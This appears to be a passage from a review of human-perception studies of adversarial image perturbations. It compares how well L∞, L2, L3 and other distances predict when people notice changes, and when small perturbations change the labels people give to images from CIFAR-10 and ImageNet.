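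Examples shown before a test can also mislead people. *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) describes a test in which workers first saw an untouched face and one attacked with a limit of 50. They then judged a mix of untouched faces and faces attacked with limits of 10 to 18, apparently on the 0-to-255 scale. Someone who had just seen such a strong perturbation might well judge a much weaker one to be untouched. For one attack, the majority answer of 11 workers was right for 47% of the images at a limit of 10 and 64% at 16. These figures combine altered and untouched faces and come from votes, so they don't show how often individuals spotted an altered face. Workers could also answer that they couldn't tell, so there is again no clear chance level.

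The structure of a perturbation also affects how often people notice it. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 images, ten from each of four attacks with a limit of 16/255 (0.063 on a 0-to-1 scale). Not all of the attacks used the whole limit.

| Attack | Average change per value | Share picked as most perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 0.054 | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 0.059 | 54% |
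| M-Attack-V2 | 0.038 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 0.030 | 30% |

The researchers told participants that exactly half of the 40 images were perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed, but all 40 were perturbed. The percentages for the four attacks therefore have to average 50%, and they show only which attacks look worse than the others. None of them, including the 84% for AnyAttack, is a detection rate, so they can't be compared with the 42% from the earlier test, in which half of the images were untouched.

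The result is still useful for ranking the attacks. People picked AnyAttack's images far more often than SSA-CWA's, although AnyAttack changed the pixels slightly less on average. The size of the changes therefore can't explain the difference between these two attacks, and the likely cause is their pattern. The two M-Attack versions made smaller changes, so size may partly explain their advantage.

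Where an attack puts its changes can also affect whether people notice them. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* compared an attack that hid its changes in texture with an ordinary one on 80 photographs, and the 35 participants missed the changes hidden in texture more often. Both attacks aimed for a wrong label with high confidence, and the ordinary one had a limit of 1.0 on a 0-to-1 scale, which allowed changes of any size. The result is therefore evidence about placement and doesn't show how visible a perturbation is at 8/255.

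How often people notice perturbations also varies with the image. Liu and colleagues found that noise attacks were harder to notice on ImageNet's complex photographs, while synthetic digits with simple shapes and clean backgrounds looked suspicious after most attacks. Contrast masking predicts this difference. It might also help explain the high rates for faces and birds, since skin is smooth and many bird photographs have a plain or blurred background, but neither study compared smooth images with textured ones.

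*RAID* (2025), a collection of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, gives an idea of how much the size of the change can vary between images under the same limit. It measures the change in each image with LPIPS, a learned distance between two pictures. The average was 0.09 at a limit of 8/255 and 0.24 at 16/255, with standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.13. An image one standard deviation above the average at 8/255 therefore scores 0.16, higher than the 0.11 for an image one standard deviation below the average at 16/255. The researchers did not test people, and they decline to call their perturbations imperceptible because LPIPS does not measure whether a change is visible.

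People also differ in how carefully they look. Half of the students in Liu and colleagues' study finished 20 side-by-side pairs in 91 seconds or less, an average of under five seconds a pair. Someone who knew where to look, or had more time, might notice more perturbations.

### Display size and the missing comparison with digits

CIFAR-10 images are only about 8 mm wide at native size on an ordinary screen. The photographs discussed so far were much larger, apart from the small traffic signs and house numbers in Liu and colleagues' study. Liu and colleagues also included CIFAR-10 images, but enlarged them to four times their original width (128 by 128 pixels, or about 34 mm wide) and surrounded them with white.

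This enlargement could determine whether people see the noise. Pixel-level noise of 8/255 on mid-grey has a contrast of about 14%. That is well below Wuerger and colleagues' threshold of about 37% for images viewed at native size from 60 cm, but more than three times the 4% threshold after fourfold enlargement. Broader patterns within the noise may still be visible at native size.

Liu and colleagues enlarged the small images but reduced the ImageNet photographs to 200 by 200 pixels. If they reduced the photographs after the attack, the resizing would have averaged neighbouring pixels and removed some of the noise. Either way, enlargement made pixel-level noise coarser in the small images only. Their finding that noise is less noticeable on ImageNet therefore reflects display size as well as texture. They chart the detection rates for CIFAR-10 but do not give the numbers in the text.

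Small images can also look suspicious before anyone alters them. Liu and colleagues note that many contain blur or unnatural edges. The clearest case was MNIST-M, a dataset of digits blended with patches of colour photographs. Students flagged 30.3% of its unaltered images when they had three examples for reference and 48.8% when they had none. For unaltered ImageNet photographs, the rate stayed below 5.5% in every experimental design. When people flag a large share of altered images that are small and odd-looking, the reason may therefore be the dataset as much as the attack.

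It isn't clear which display size gives the fairest test. People viewing a CIFAR-10 photograph on a screen would probably enlarge it to see what it shows, and papers usually print such images enlarged, but someone scrolling past thumbnails wouldn't enlarge them. Studies that report a detection rate for CIFAR-10 should also report the image's size on the screen and the viewing distance, though online studies rarely control the distance.

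Printing also changes how visible a perturbation is. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which examines attacks on software that reads marks on ballots, treats perturbations below 8/255 as unnoticeable on a screen but allows up to 16/255 for printed ballots. The researchers based these limits on their own judgement of simple greyscale images, not on a test with participants.

No study appears to have measured how often people notice perturbations in both MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the same participants, task and display. Liu and colleagues used coloured versions of digits instead of the original grey images, so their study lacks the plain black background that makes noise on MNIST so obvious. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* and Harding and colleagues' study used MNIST itself, but neither asked people to find altered images among untouched ones. Based on models of vision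 and the contrast of the noise, one would expect people to notice a change of 0.3 on almost every digit and a change of 8/255 on only some photographs.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* describes one human test for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. No participant sees the same picture at two perturbation levels, so no one can compare versions from memory, as was possible with the birds. Untouched images serve as attention checks, and the passing score differs between the datasets because people find clean CIFAR-10 images harder to name than clean digits. The results so far are computer stand-ins for human answers. The test also asks people to name the picture, so even with real participants it would measure whether the labels they gave changed, not whether they noticed the noise.

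## Testing whether any pixel distance predicts noticing

If people notice many perturbations of 8/255, the limit may be too large, or the L∞ norm may be the wrong way to measure a perturbation. If the norm is wrong, no single limit would separate visible changes from invisible ones. Studies that test one limit at a time can't distinguish these explanations, but an experiment by Sen and colleagues can, because it doesn't depend on a limit and tests every Lp norm at once.

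### The hypothesis behind pixel norms

Pixel norms would predict noticing if the following hypothesis were true. For some value of p, every photograph x has a threshold r(x), and a typical person sees no difference between x and an altered version x′ as long as

‖x′ − x‖_p < r(x).

Under this hypothesis, the person always sees a difference once the norm reaches r(x). Each photograph may have its own threshold, which makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy than if one limit applied to a whole dataset, as is usual. But within one photograph, every just-noticeable change must have the same norm, whatever the change looks like.

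To test this without knowing p or r(x), Sen and colleagues used perturbations in which s values all change by the same amount a. They raised values below 128 and lowered the rest, so a could go up to 128 on the 0-to-255 scale without pushing any value out of range. (All values of a below are on that scale.) The norm of such a perturbation is a·s^(1/p). Take two perturbations of the same photograph with the same s, and suppose that people first notice them at a₁ and a₂. Under the hypothesis, both then have a norm of r(x), so

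a₁·s^(1/p) = r(x) = a₂·s^(1/p).

The factor s^(1/p) is the same on both sides, so a₁ = a₂ for every p above zero. If people notice one perturbation at a smaller a than the other, none of these norms can correctly predict noticing.

A second prediction is about perturbations that change different numbers of values, s. Since a = r(x)/s^(1/p), people should notice a perturbation at a smaller a when it changes more values, if p is positive and finite. Under the L∞ norm, they should notice it at the same a whatever s is. Under the L0 norm, a should make no difference.

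### Ten ways to alter a panda, a macaw and a cat

The researchers took three ImageNet photographs that often appear in papers on adversarial examples and altered each in ten ways. Eight of the alterations were simple patterns, and two came from attacks on the network Inception V3. The table gives the medians they report.

| Perturbation | Values changed (s) | Median a when people noticed |
|---|---|---|
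| Red value of the centre pixel | 1 | people gave up in 51% of trials |
| Red value of one random pixel | 1 | people gave up in 52% of trials |
| Red values of 288 scattered pixels | 288 | 57.5 (panda), 62 (cat) |
| All three values of 96 scattered pixels | 288 | 31 (panda) |
| Red values of 288 pixels around the eyes | 288 | 37 (cat) |
| Centred block of 8 by 12 pixels | 288 | 35 (cat) |
| Centred square of 101 by 101 pixels | 30,603 | 6 (panda), 12 (cat) |
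| Whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 (panda), 8.5 (macaw) |
| Single-step attack | up to 268,203 | about 4 per value (panda) |
| Multi-step attack | up to 268,203 | about 2 per value (macaw) |

The participants were 68 Mechanical Turk workers with a record of reliable work. In each trial, a worker saw the original photograph and pressed an arrow key to strengthen the perturbation one step at a time. They could also step back, as far as the original. They submitted the picture when it first looked different, or gave up if they still saw no difference at a = 128.

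Four extra trials checked whether people were paying attention. In each, the photograph stayed the same until step 20 and then suddenly became very noisy. The researchers dropped anyone who submitted before step 18 or after step 22 in any of these trials, which left 42 of the 68 participants.

### Equal norms, unequal visibility

The cat gives the clearest result. People noticed 288 scattered red changes at a median of 62, but noticed the same number around the eyes at 37. Every norm predicts the same threshold for both. Sen and colleagues had expected the difference because people look at eyes. Another possible reason is that changes close together form a patch, which is easier to see than isolated dots.

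On the panda, people noticed scattered red-only changes at 57.5 and scattered changes to all three channels at 31, although both altered 288 values. Red supplies only about a fifth of a grey pixel's light, so changing all three channels alters a pixel's brightness roughly five times as much as changing red alone. This outweighs the effect of altering only a third as many pixels.

The second prediction also failed on the panda. People noticed the centred square at a median of 6 and the change to the whole picture at 9.5, although the whole picture has nearly nine times as many values. Under the L2 norm, they should have noticed the whole-picture change at about 2. Sen and colleagues suggest that the square's edge, which a change to the whole picture lacks, stood out against the panda's black and white fur.

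The three common norms also fail individually, and so does L1:

- Under L1, the just-noticeable attack on the panda was 120 times as large as the just-noticeable set of all-channel dots (1,068,581 against 8,928).
- Under L2, the just-noticeable change to the whole macaw was four times as large as the just-noticeable attack (4,402 against 1,049).
- Under L∞, people noticed the large square on the cat at 12 and the small block at 35.
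- Under L0, a threshold would depend only on the number of changed values, but people noticed perturbations with very different numbers of changes once a was large enough.

Sen and colleagues ran nine significance tests and divided their 1% significance level by nine, so each test needed a p-value below about 0.0011. The weakest result, for the two kinds of dots on the panda, had a p-value of 0.0002. They seem to have picked some of the comparisons after looking at the data, which makes a low p-value weaker evidence. But the three photographs have only 21 pairs of patterns with equal s. Dividing the significance level by 21 instead of nine gives a threshold of about 0.0005, and both of their equal-s comparisons still pass.

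### Three other distances

The researchers then checked whether three other distances gave the same value for every just-noticeable change. Earth mover's distance treats each picture as a collection of pixel values and measures how far the values must move to turn one collection into the other. It was much larger for just-noticeable changes to the whole cat than for those to the small block. The L1 norm failed similarly, because both measures grow with the total amount of change.

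SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure, gave different scores to the whole-picture change and the single-step attack on the panda. Mantiuk (2025), in *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*, tested 34 image-quality measures and found that SSIM gives too much weight to fine detail. That could be why its scores differ between an even change and fine noise.

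The remaining distance compared 2,048 internal features of Inception V3. On the macaw, its median was 1.8 for just-noticeable red dots and 13.6 for the just-noticeable attack. The gap is expected, since the attack was designed to change that network's output. A distance based on the attacked network's features will tend to exaggerate how visible the attack is.

### Why the L3 norm came closest

No norm fits all the thresholds, but the results can still suggest which comes closest. Suppose that people first notice s₁ changes at a₁ and s₂ changes at a₂. Setting the two norms equal gives

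p = ln(s₂/s₁) / ln(a₁/a₂).

Applied to the medians above, the formula gives a different p for each pair.

| Just-noticeable changes compared | Thresholds | Implied p |
|---|---|---|
| Panda: red dots and single-step attack | 57.5 and 4 | 2.6 |
| Panda: all-channel dots and single-step attack | 31 and 4 | 3.3 |
| Cat: small block and large square | 35 and 12 | 4.4 |
| Panda: all-channel dots and whole picture | 31 and 9.5 | 5.8 |
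| Panda: large square and whole picture | 6 and 9.5 | none above zero |

Sen and colleagues looked for the best compromise by minimising

SD[ ρ(x′, x) / ρ(x, 0) ],

where ρ is the distance they were testing, x′ is a picture that someone found just noticeably different, and 0 is an image with every value at zero. Dividing by ρ(x, 0) puts the different distances on a comparable scale. They calculated the standard deviation for each photograph over all participants and perturbations, leaving out trials in which people gave up. The L3 norm had the smallest spread, although its values still varied considerably.

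A serious weakness of this criterion is that it measures absolute rather than relative spread. The two L1 values for the panda, 8,928 and 1,068,581, would be about 0.03% and 3% of the photograph's norm if its average pixel value were 128. By this criterion they are only three percentage points apart, even though one is about 120 times the other. The spread also includes differences between people as well as between perturbations, so even a perfect measure would have some.

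Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, used a better criterion on the same data. For each photograph, they found a typical just-noticeable distance for each of the ten perturbations and divided the largest by the smallest. A measure that matched human perception would give a ratio of 1. They calculated the typical distance both as the median, excluding trials in which people gave up, and as the first quartile, counting those trials as infinite.

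| Photograph and method | L2 | L3 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda, median | 142.6 | 17.8 | 14 |
| Macaw, median | 95.7 | 11.9 | 14.3 |
| Cat, median | 89.7 | 11.2 | 14 |
| Panda, first quartile | 163 | 20.3 | 17.1 |
| Macaw, first quartile | 45.9 | 5.7 | 21.6 |
| Cat, first quartile | 61.4 | 7.6 | 24.2 |

L3 is best for the macaw and the cat, and L∞ for the panda. Even the lowest ratio, 5.7, means that one just-noticeable change was nearly six times as large as another. The ratios were about 300 to 850 for the network features and above 10,000 for L1, earth mover's distance and SSIM. Each ratio depends only on the two most extreme perturbations, so the single-value changes have a large influence. Changing one value adds almost nothing to a total, so measures that add up all the changes do especially badly.

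Leaving out the trials in which people gave up also distorts the medians. The panda's L1 ratio was 73,853, which implies that people who reported seeing a change to a single red value did so at a median of 34.5. That is lower than the 57.5 for 288 scattered red values, although one changed dot shouldn't be easier to see than 288. Perhaps some people reported changes they hadn't seen, or happened to be looking at the right pixel. About half of the single-value trials ended without anyone noticing the change, so the median is a poor measure of how visible it was.

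An exponent near 3 does agree with other research on vision. To, Lovell and colleagues (2008), in *Summation of perceptual cues in natural visual scenes*, asked people to rate how different two photographs looked when an object's colour, size or position changed, or when part of the scene became blurred. Some pairs differed in one way and others in two. If the separate changes had ratings R₁ and R₂, the formula

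R = (R₁^m + R₂^m)^(1/m)

best predicted the rating for both together when m was 2.84. Two changes rated 20 each would therefore give a combined rating of about 25.5, rather than 40. To and colleagues also cite an exponent of about 3.5 for detecting combinations of striped patterns, and 4 for detecting objects in natural scenes. However, their own formula combines people's ratings of whole changes, not raw pixel differences, so it doesn't show that L3 is the right pixel norm.

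### Limits of the experiment

Three photographs are enough to disprove a hypothesis about every photograph, but too few to estimate how badly the norms usually fail. The experiment also included no digits, so it doesn't show how much the visibility of equal-norm changes varies on MNIST's flat background.

Participants used their own computers and tablets, so screen brightness and viewing distance varied. This affects the thresholds more than the comparisons between perturbations, because the same people saw all ten. But the researchers shuffled the trials once and used that order for everyone, so practice or tiredness could have affected some perturbations more than others. This matters most for small differences, such as 6 against 9.5 on the panda.

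People also decided for themselves when a difference was noticeable, and a cautious person would wait longer than a confident one. They could always return to the original, which a real inspector may not have. Because each key press changed the picture in place, the flicker might have made some changes easier to spot than in two separate pictures. The thresholds therefore apply at best to the side-by-side test, and don't show when a picture looks altered on its own.

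### Other tests of equal-sized changes

Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) had already tested a similar idea under stricter laboratory conditions in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*. They used a calibrated display, six photographs and 120 trials per distortion. In each trial, an observer saw a photograph and a distorted copy for one second each, in random order, and chose the more distorted one. The threshold was the distortion strength at which the observer was right 75% of the time. Because observers had to choose in every trial, being cautious about reporting a distortion couldn't raise their thresholds.

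The researchers chose the distortions using mathematical models of vision. A model turns a picture x into a set of responses f(x). If the picture changes by a small amount α in a direction e of length 1, the responses shift by about α√λ, where λ depends on the direction. If people notice a change once the responses shift by a fixed amount, the smallest α they notice is proportional to 1/√λ. For plain pixel distance, f(x) is x and λ is 1 in every direction, so all changes with the same L2 norm should be equally visible. For each of the other models, the researchers calculated the directions with the largest and smallest λ, in which changes should be easiest and hardest to see.

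People's detection thresholds depended on the direction of the change. In an experiment with 19 observers, every model trained on human ratings of image quality beat plain pixel distance in at least one of its two predictions. The best models adjusted their responses to local brightness and contrast, much as contrast masking would suggest. A general neural network matched the quality ratings about as well as the best of these models (correlations of 0.86 and 0.82) but was much worse at predicting what people could detect, so agreement with quality ratings is weak evidence that a measure predicts what people notice.

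The method tests only the two most extreme directions for each model, so it can't distinguish models that differ only in the directions between them, as *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) points out. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) also uses forced choices to find a visibility threshold, and then uses it to check whether image-quality measures match human perception.

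No study appears to have repeated Sen and colleagues' experiment with new participants, but later work on attacks supports the view that perturbations with equal norms can differ in visibility. *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* compares four attacks using L2 and a distance derived from SSIM. Accuracy is again the share of faces, altered and untouched, that a majority of workers judged correctly.

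| Attack and limit | Average L2 | SSIM-based distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits, 20 | 6.7 | 0.033 | 54% |
| Square, 12 | 8.5 | 0.033 | 71% |
| NES, 50 | 9.1 | 0.062 | 82% |
| Square, 14 | 10.0 | 0.047 | 60% |
| Square, 20 | 15.0 | 0.059 | 97% |

The first two attacks have the same SSIM-based distance, but accuracy differs by 17 percentage points. At a limit of 20, people judged 97% of the faces correctly for Square and 54% for Bandits. One reason is that Square always uses its full limit, while the others can stop early. The paper concludes that neither measure has a linear relationship with human accuracy. That is a demanding standard, because even with an ideal measure, accuracy must level off as it nears 100%. The reversals in the table are better evidence, such as the higher accuracy for NES at an L2 of 9.1 than for Square at 10.0. The 60% for Square may be a fluke, though,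 since accuracy was higher at both the smaller and the larger limits.

L2 also doesn't explain why AnyAttack's images looked more perturbed than SSA-CWA's in the test by Zhao and colleagues, since AnyAttack's L2 change per value was slightly smaller (0.057 against 0.061). Some researchers now report other measures alongside the L∞ limit. *RAID* gives SSIM scores because the limit alone doesn't show how much a picture has changed. The scores average 0.85 at 8/255 and 0.63 at 16/255, where 1 means identical images. Sen and colleagues' results suggest that such scores don't reliably predict whether people notice a change either.

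### Asking people to rank altered images

*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) replaced the pixel-distance norm with people's choices. Its program makes a batch of altered images and hides any that the classifier still labels correctly. A person then picks the ones that look closest to the original, and the program makes the next batch from those. The search uses only these choices, so nobody has to measure the difference numerically. The researchers had noticed that pixel distance could be misleading, as with a stop sign that looked fuzzy after an average change of only 4%.

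Salamati and colleagues also tested whether people agree with one another and with the L1 norm. Twenty students and researchers saw ten original images from CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, each with up to 20 altered versions that fooled the classifier. For each original, they picked the five versions that looked closest to it. On average, a participant's picks differed from the group's average choice by 0.73 out of five, while the five versions closest by L1 norm differed from it by 1.18. They conclude that people agree with one another and that the L1 norm ranks images differently.

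The gap is small, though. By the paper's formula, two participants shared about 4.2 of their five picks on average, and a participant shared about 3.8 with the L1 norm. Chance agreement also depends on how many altered versions people could choose from, which the paper doesn't report. With 20 versions, two random sets of five would share 1.25 picks on average, but with six they would share about 4.2, as many as the participants did. The task also measures which images look closest, not whether people notice a change, and a participant might have seen a difference in all of them.

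## Small perturbations that change what people see in an image

A small pixel distance doesn't guarantee that people will give an altered image the same label as the original. Sharif and colleagues showed this by altering images to mislead people while staying within the distances used in earlier work. Their participants misnamed almost all of the altered digits and between 43% and 64% of the altered photographs. However, the changes to the photographs were more than three times today's usual limit of 8/255, so these results don't show whether labels also change at that limit.

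### Altering images to mislead people

Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people in the United States through Prolific and ran three studies, one for each of the common norms. Each person labelled 25 images, choosing from ten digits or ten kinds of object, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In each study, one group saw original images, another saw copies altered to mislead a classifier, and a third saw copies altered to mislead both people and the classifier. The two kinds of altered copy were about equally far from the originals, so the size of the changes can't explain why one misled people more than the other.

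| Images and distance | Originals | Attack on the classifier only | Changes meant to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4.5–5% of pixels changed | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the share of images that people labelled correctly.

JSMA, the attack used on the digit classifier, changed an average of 38 pixels per image. A member of the team made the misleading versions by hand in a photo editor, checking the classifier's answers along the way and changing as few pixels as possible (35 on average). None of these versions was labelled correctly by most people. The people who saw them were nearly as confident as those who saw the originals (4.19 compared with 4.47), so they probably saw a different digit rather than an unreadable one.

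The hand-edited digits show what an L0 limit allows, but they aren't evidence of what attacks usually produce, since JSMA changed slightly more pixels and left the digits readable. Sharif and colleagues make the same point and add that published adversarial examples may still be imperceptible because the norm isn't the only constraint on attacks.

A program made all the altered photographs by attacking the classifier while keeping the structural similarity score (SSIM) high for one group's photographs and low for the other's. It wasn't designed to make one thing look like another to people, such as a cat like a dog. People's average confidence fell from above 4.3 for the originals to about 3 for the low-SSIM versions, which suggests that many of these photographs had become hard to recognise without clearly showing something else. The paper doesn't report which wrong labels people chose.

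Both limits for photographs were large by current standards. An L∞ change of 0.1 is about 25/255, more than three times the usual 8/255. An L2 change of 6 is 12 times the limit on the RobustBench leaderboard and, if spread evenly, changes each value by about 28/255. Sharif and colleagues chose 6 because they found no published limit. They took 0.1 from Goodfellow and colleagues, who applied it to rescaled images, where it corresponds to about 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it might be impossible to mislead people at smaller limits.

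Even the attack that wasn't meant to mislead people lowered their accuracy from 91% to 79% at an L∞ of 0.1. An attack that didn't also keep SSIM high might have lowered it further. On the other hand, the classifier was Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, and later research found that attacks on such networks are much more likely to change what people see.

### Whether labels change at 8/255

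In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained a large network and tested it on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They attacked the images with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at today's limit on perturbation size. The network labelled 73.71% of the images correctly under attack and got the other 2,629 wrong.

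Three members of the research team then labelled all 2,629 attacked images and marked their confidence in each label as low or high. They also labelled each original image after seeing its attacked version. The AI model GPT-4 labelled the attacked images as a fourth rater. To avoid counting lucky guesses, the researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one of the people did so with high confidence.

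By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid, which is 28% of the images that fooled the network and about 7% of the whole test set. For 39% of the invalid images, or roughly 280, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images "deceptive" and report that they clearly depict the wrong class. For example, one image of a horse looked like a dog after the change. They call the remaining invalid images "ambiguous" because they no longer clearly show any object.

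The paper's estimate of human accuracy, 90.46%, is a separate calculation. On average, each of the three people labelled about 1,675 of the 2,629 images correctly, or 64%. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also label correctly all 7,371 images that the network got right, which gives

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%.

GPT-4 labelled 1,160 of the attacked images correctly, so the same calculation gives it 85.31%. Its answers affect the number of invalid images but not the human average.

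Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate of 90.46% accuracy counts the other 7,371 images as correctly labelled, although the raters never saw them. Even on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, Sharif and colleagues' participants mislabelled 7% to 9%. If Bartoldson and colleagues' raters had mislabelled 5% of the 7,371, the estimate would fall to about 86.8%. The published figure is therefore an upper estimate of these raters' accuracy on the full set.

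The 90.46% figure also doesn't measure how many mistakes the attack caused. The raters' accuracy on the 2,629 images was 25% lower after the attack. If that means percentage points, they labelled about 89% of the originals correctly, and the attack added about 660 mistakes per person. Those mistakes account for 6.6 points of the 9.5-point gap between 90.46% and 100%. The rest comes from images that people would probably have found difficult anyway. The network had labelled only 93.68% of the unaltered test images correctly, so the 2,629 include about 630 that it got wrong before any attack.

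The choice of raters is another weakness. All three knew CIFAR-10 and the purpose of the study, and each labelled 5,258 images over several days, at home or in the office. Knowing the dataset may have helped them recognise damaged images, while knowing that the images were attacked may have made them doubt a correct first impression. With only three people, the study can't show how much the general public would vary. Still, each rater's drop of at least 21% is large enough to show that perturbations within 8/255 can change labels.

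Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas to the results of many training runs and found that robust accuracy should level off near 90%, even with unlimited data and computing power. They note that this limit roughly matches their human estimate, and they take the match as evidence that invalid images explain the limit. The match is suggestive, but the human estimate comes from attacks on one network. Attacks on another would produce different images, and perhaps a different share of invalid ones.

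Invalid images also affect how to interpret benchmark scores, because a classifier that agreed with people on every attacked image would be marked wrong whenever an attack had changed what people saw. After Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 invalid images, their network's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimated human score rose to 96.46%. Training may have the same problem. In one example, the weaker attack used during training turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog, but the label remained "horse".

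RobustBench still ranks this network first for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 73.71%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first. A modified version called MeanSparse scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, but another attack reduced this to 73.10%, so it ranks second. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust networks on this leaderboard, none published after 2024. The highest published score therefore remains well below Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate for people.

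No larger human study of this benchmark appears to exist, although Bartoldson and colleagues put some of their images in an online quiz so that others could add to the estimate. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an informal demonstration at the same limit. An audience saw two attacked images with a short list of labels, and most people made the same mistakes as the classifier, labelling a house as a road and a sea as a mountain. Two chosen images are enough to show that such changes are possible, but too few to estimate how common they are.

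The short list of answers may also have made people more likely to agree with the classifier. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and networks on adversarial images depends heavily on which answers people can choose from. When the researchers controlled for the answer choices and other details of the design, agreement fell nearly to chance.

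### Attacks on robust networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared attacks on ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They perturbed ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, using versions of one network design that differed only in their adversarial training. In the experiments, 119 Mechanical Turk workers saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animal categories.

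The largest perturbations in the main comparison had an L2 norm of 30, or about 20/255 per value if spread evenly. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by an L2 of about 130. The researchers estimated that random perturbations of up to 30 don't stop people from recognising the object. Perturbations made to fool an ordinary network also had almost no effect on people. But when the attack targeted a network trained to resist L2 changes of up to 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category.

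The attack could also steer people towards a chosen category. At the same L2 of 30, people picked the intended category 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Mixing in part of a real photograph from that category, up to the same L2 limit, had almost no effect. People's answers changed little when Gaziv and colleagues varied the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so the brief display doesn't seem to explain the results.

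An L2 of 30 is far above 6.1, the most that the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 allows. Even with the most effective network, the share of people choosing the intended category didn't exceed 10% until the L2 reached about 9. The study therefore doesn't show that people change their labels at the ImageNet limit, although some do at the CIFAR-10 limit. The CIFAR-10 limit lets each pixel value change twice as much, and the dataset's tiny photographs also give people less detail.

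Training a network to resist larger changes didn't always make its perturbations more misleading to people. Perturbations from a network trained to resist changes of up to 3 were more effective than those from networks trained at 1 or 10. The perturbations had to be about twice as large for people to make a similar number of mistakes to a second network with the same training.

### Why these perturbations look meaningful

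The perturbation that fools an ordinary network usually looks like noise, but Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, found recognisable shapes in it. They suspected that each network's perturbation contained only part of a shape, hidden by noise specific to that network. If so, averaging many perturbations of the same image should weaken the noise and fill in the shape.

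Researchers took 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes and attacked each one using 270 networks. Each network received ten copies of the photograph with slightly different random noise, which gave 2,700 perturbations per photograph. They averaged these and increased the contrast of the result. Participants saw the averaged perturbation without the photograph and chose the photograph's class from the 20 options. They were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The researchers did not test people on perturbations from a single network, but a classifier identified those correctly only about 5% of the time, compared with 56% for the averaged ones.

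Menn and colleagues report that an attack designed to cause any wrong answer tends to produce a faint negative of the object, which lowers the contrast of the features that identify it. They call this masking, though it is unrelated to contrast masking in human vision. An attack designed to cause a particular wrong answer instead adds features of the new class. In their examples, a hen's comb became larger and redder, like a cock's, and a Siamese cat gained orange fur and stronger stripes, like a tiger's.

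The shapes also seem to help fool the networks. For one attack, changing every value by 0.02 in the directions given by the averaged perturbation lowered the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%. Across three attacks, changing only the values inside the object's outline lowered accuracy to between 32% and 37%, while changing only the background left it at 61% to 69%. The objects covered less area than the backgrounds, so the number of changed values can't explain the difference.

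However, people can recognise a shape in a magnified perturbation without being able to see it in the photograph. For example, faintly adding a negative of a frog to a picture of a frog leaves a frog with slightly less contrast. Menn and colleagues' human test therefore shows that the perturbations contain meaningful structure, but not that people would label the altered photographs differently.

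Menn and colleagues use a simple classifier to explain why adversarial training makes this structure easier to see. Suppose two pixels, x₁ and x₂, have equal values in every natural image. A classifier that calculates w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ then gives the same result for any pair of weights with the same sum. The pairs of weights below all work equally well on natural images, but they differ under attack. The last column gives √(w₁² + w₂²), the change in output caused by the most effective perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.

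| Weights | Most effective perturbation | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and −2 | raise x₁ and lower x₂ | 3.61 |
| 1 and 0 | raise x₁ only | 1.00 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | raise both equally | 0.71 |

With weights of 3 and −2, the attack pushes the two pixel values apart, which never happens in natural images and would look like noise. With equal weights, the best attack changes both pixels together, as a real change in the scene would. Adversarial training favours weights like those in the last row because they give an attacker the least influence. Menn and colleagues argue that it similarly reduces noise in a network's gradient and spreads the gradient over more of the relevant features. Because an attack follows the gradient, its perturbation would then look more like part of an object. They don't test this explanation by training networks.

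This explanation fits Gaziv and colleagues' results, but robust networks don't necessarily recognise objects as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four networks trained to resist changes of 4/255 on ImageNet. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two of the networks would confidently choose different classes. Sixty people then chose between those two classes, with ten judging each picture.

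The four networks agreed with individual people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. For the same pictures, the majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. The networks' overall average had to be 50%, because the two networks compared on each picture always disagreed and exactly one of them matched each person's answer. But a network that categorised pictures as people do would have scored around 86%, pulling others below 50%, and none of the four came close. On the same pictures, 17 other robust networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

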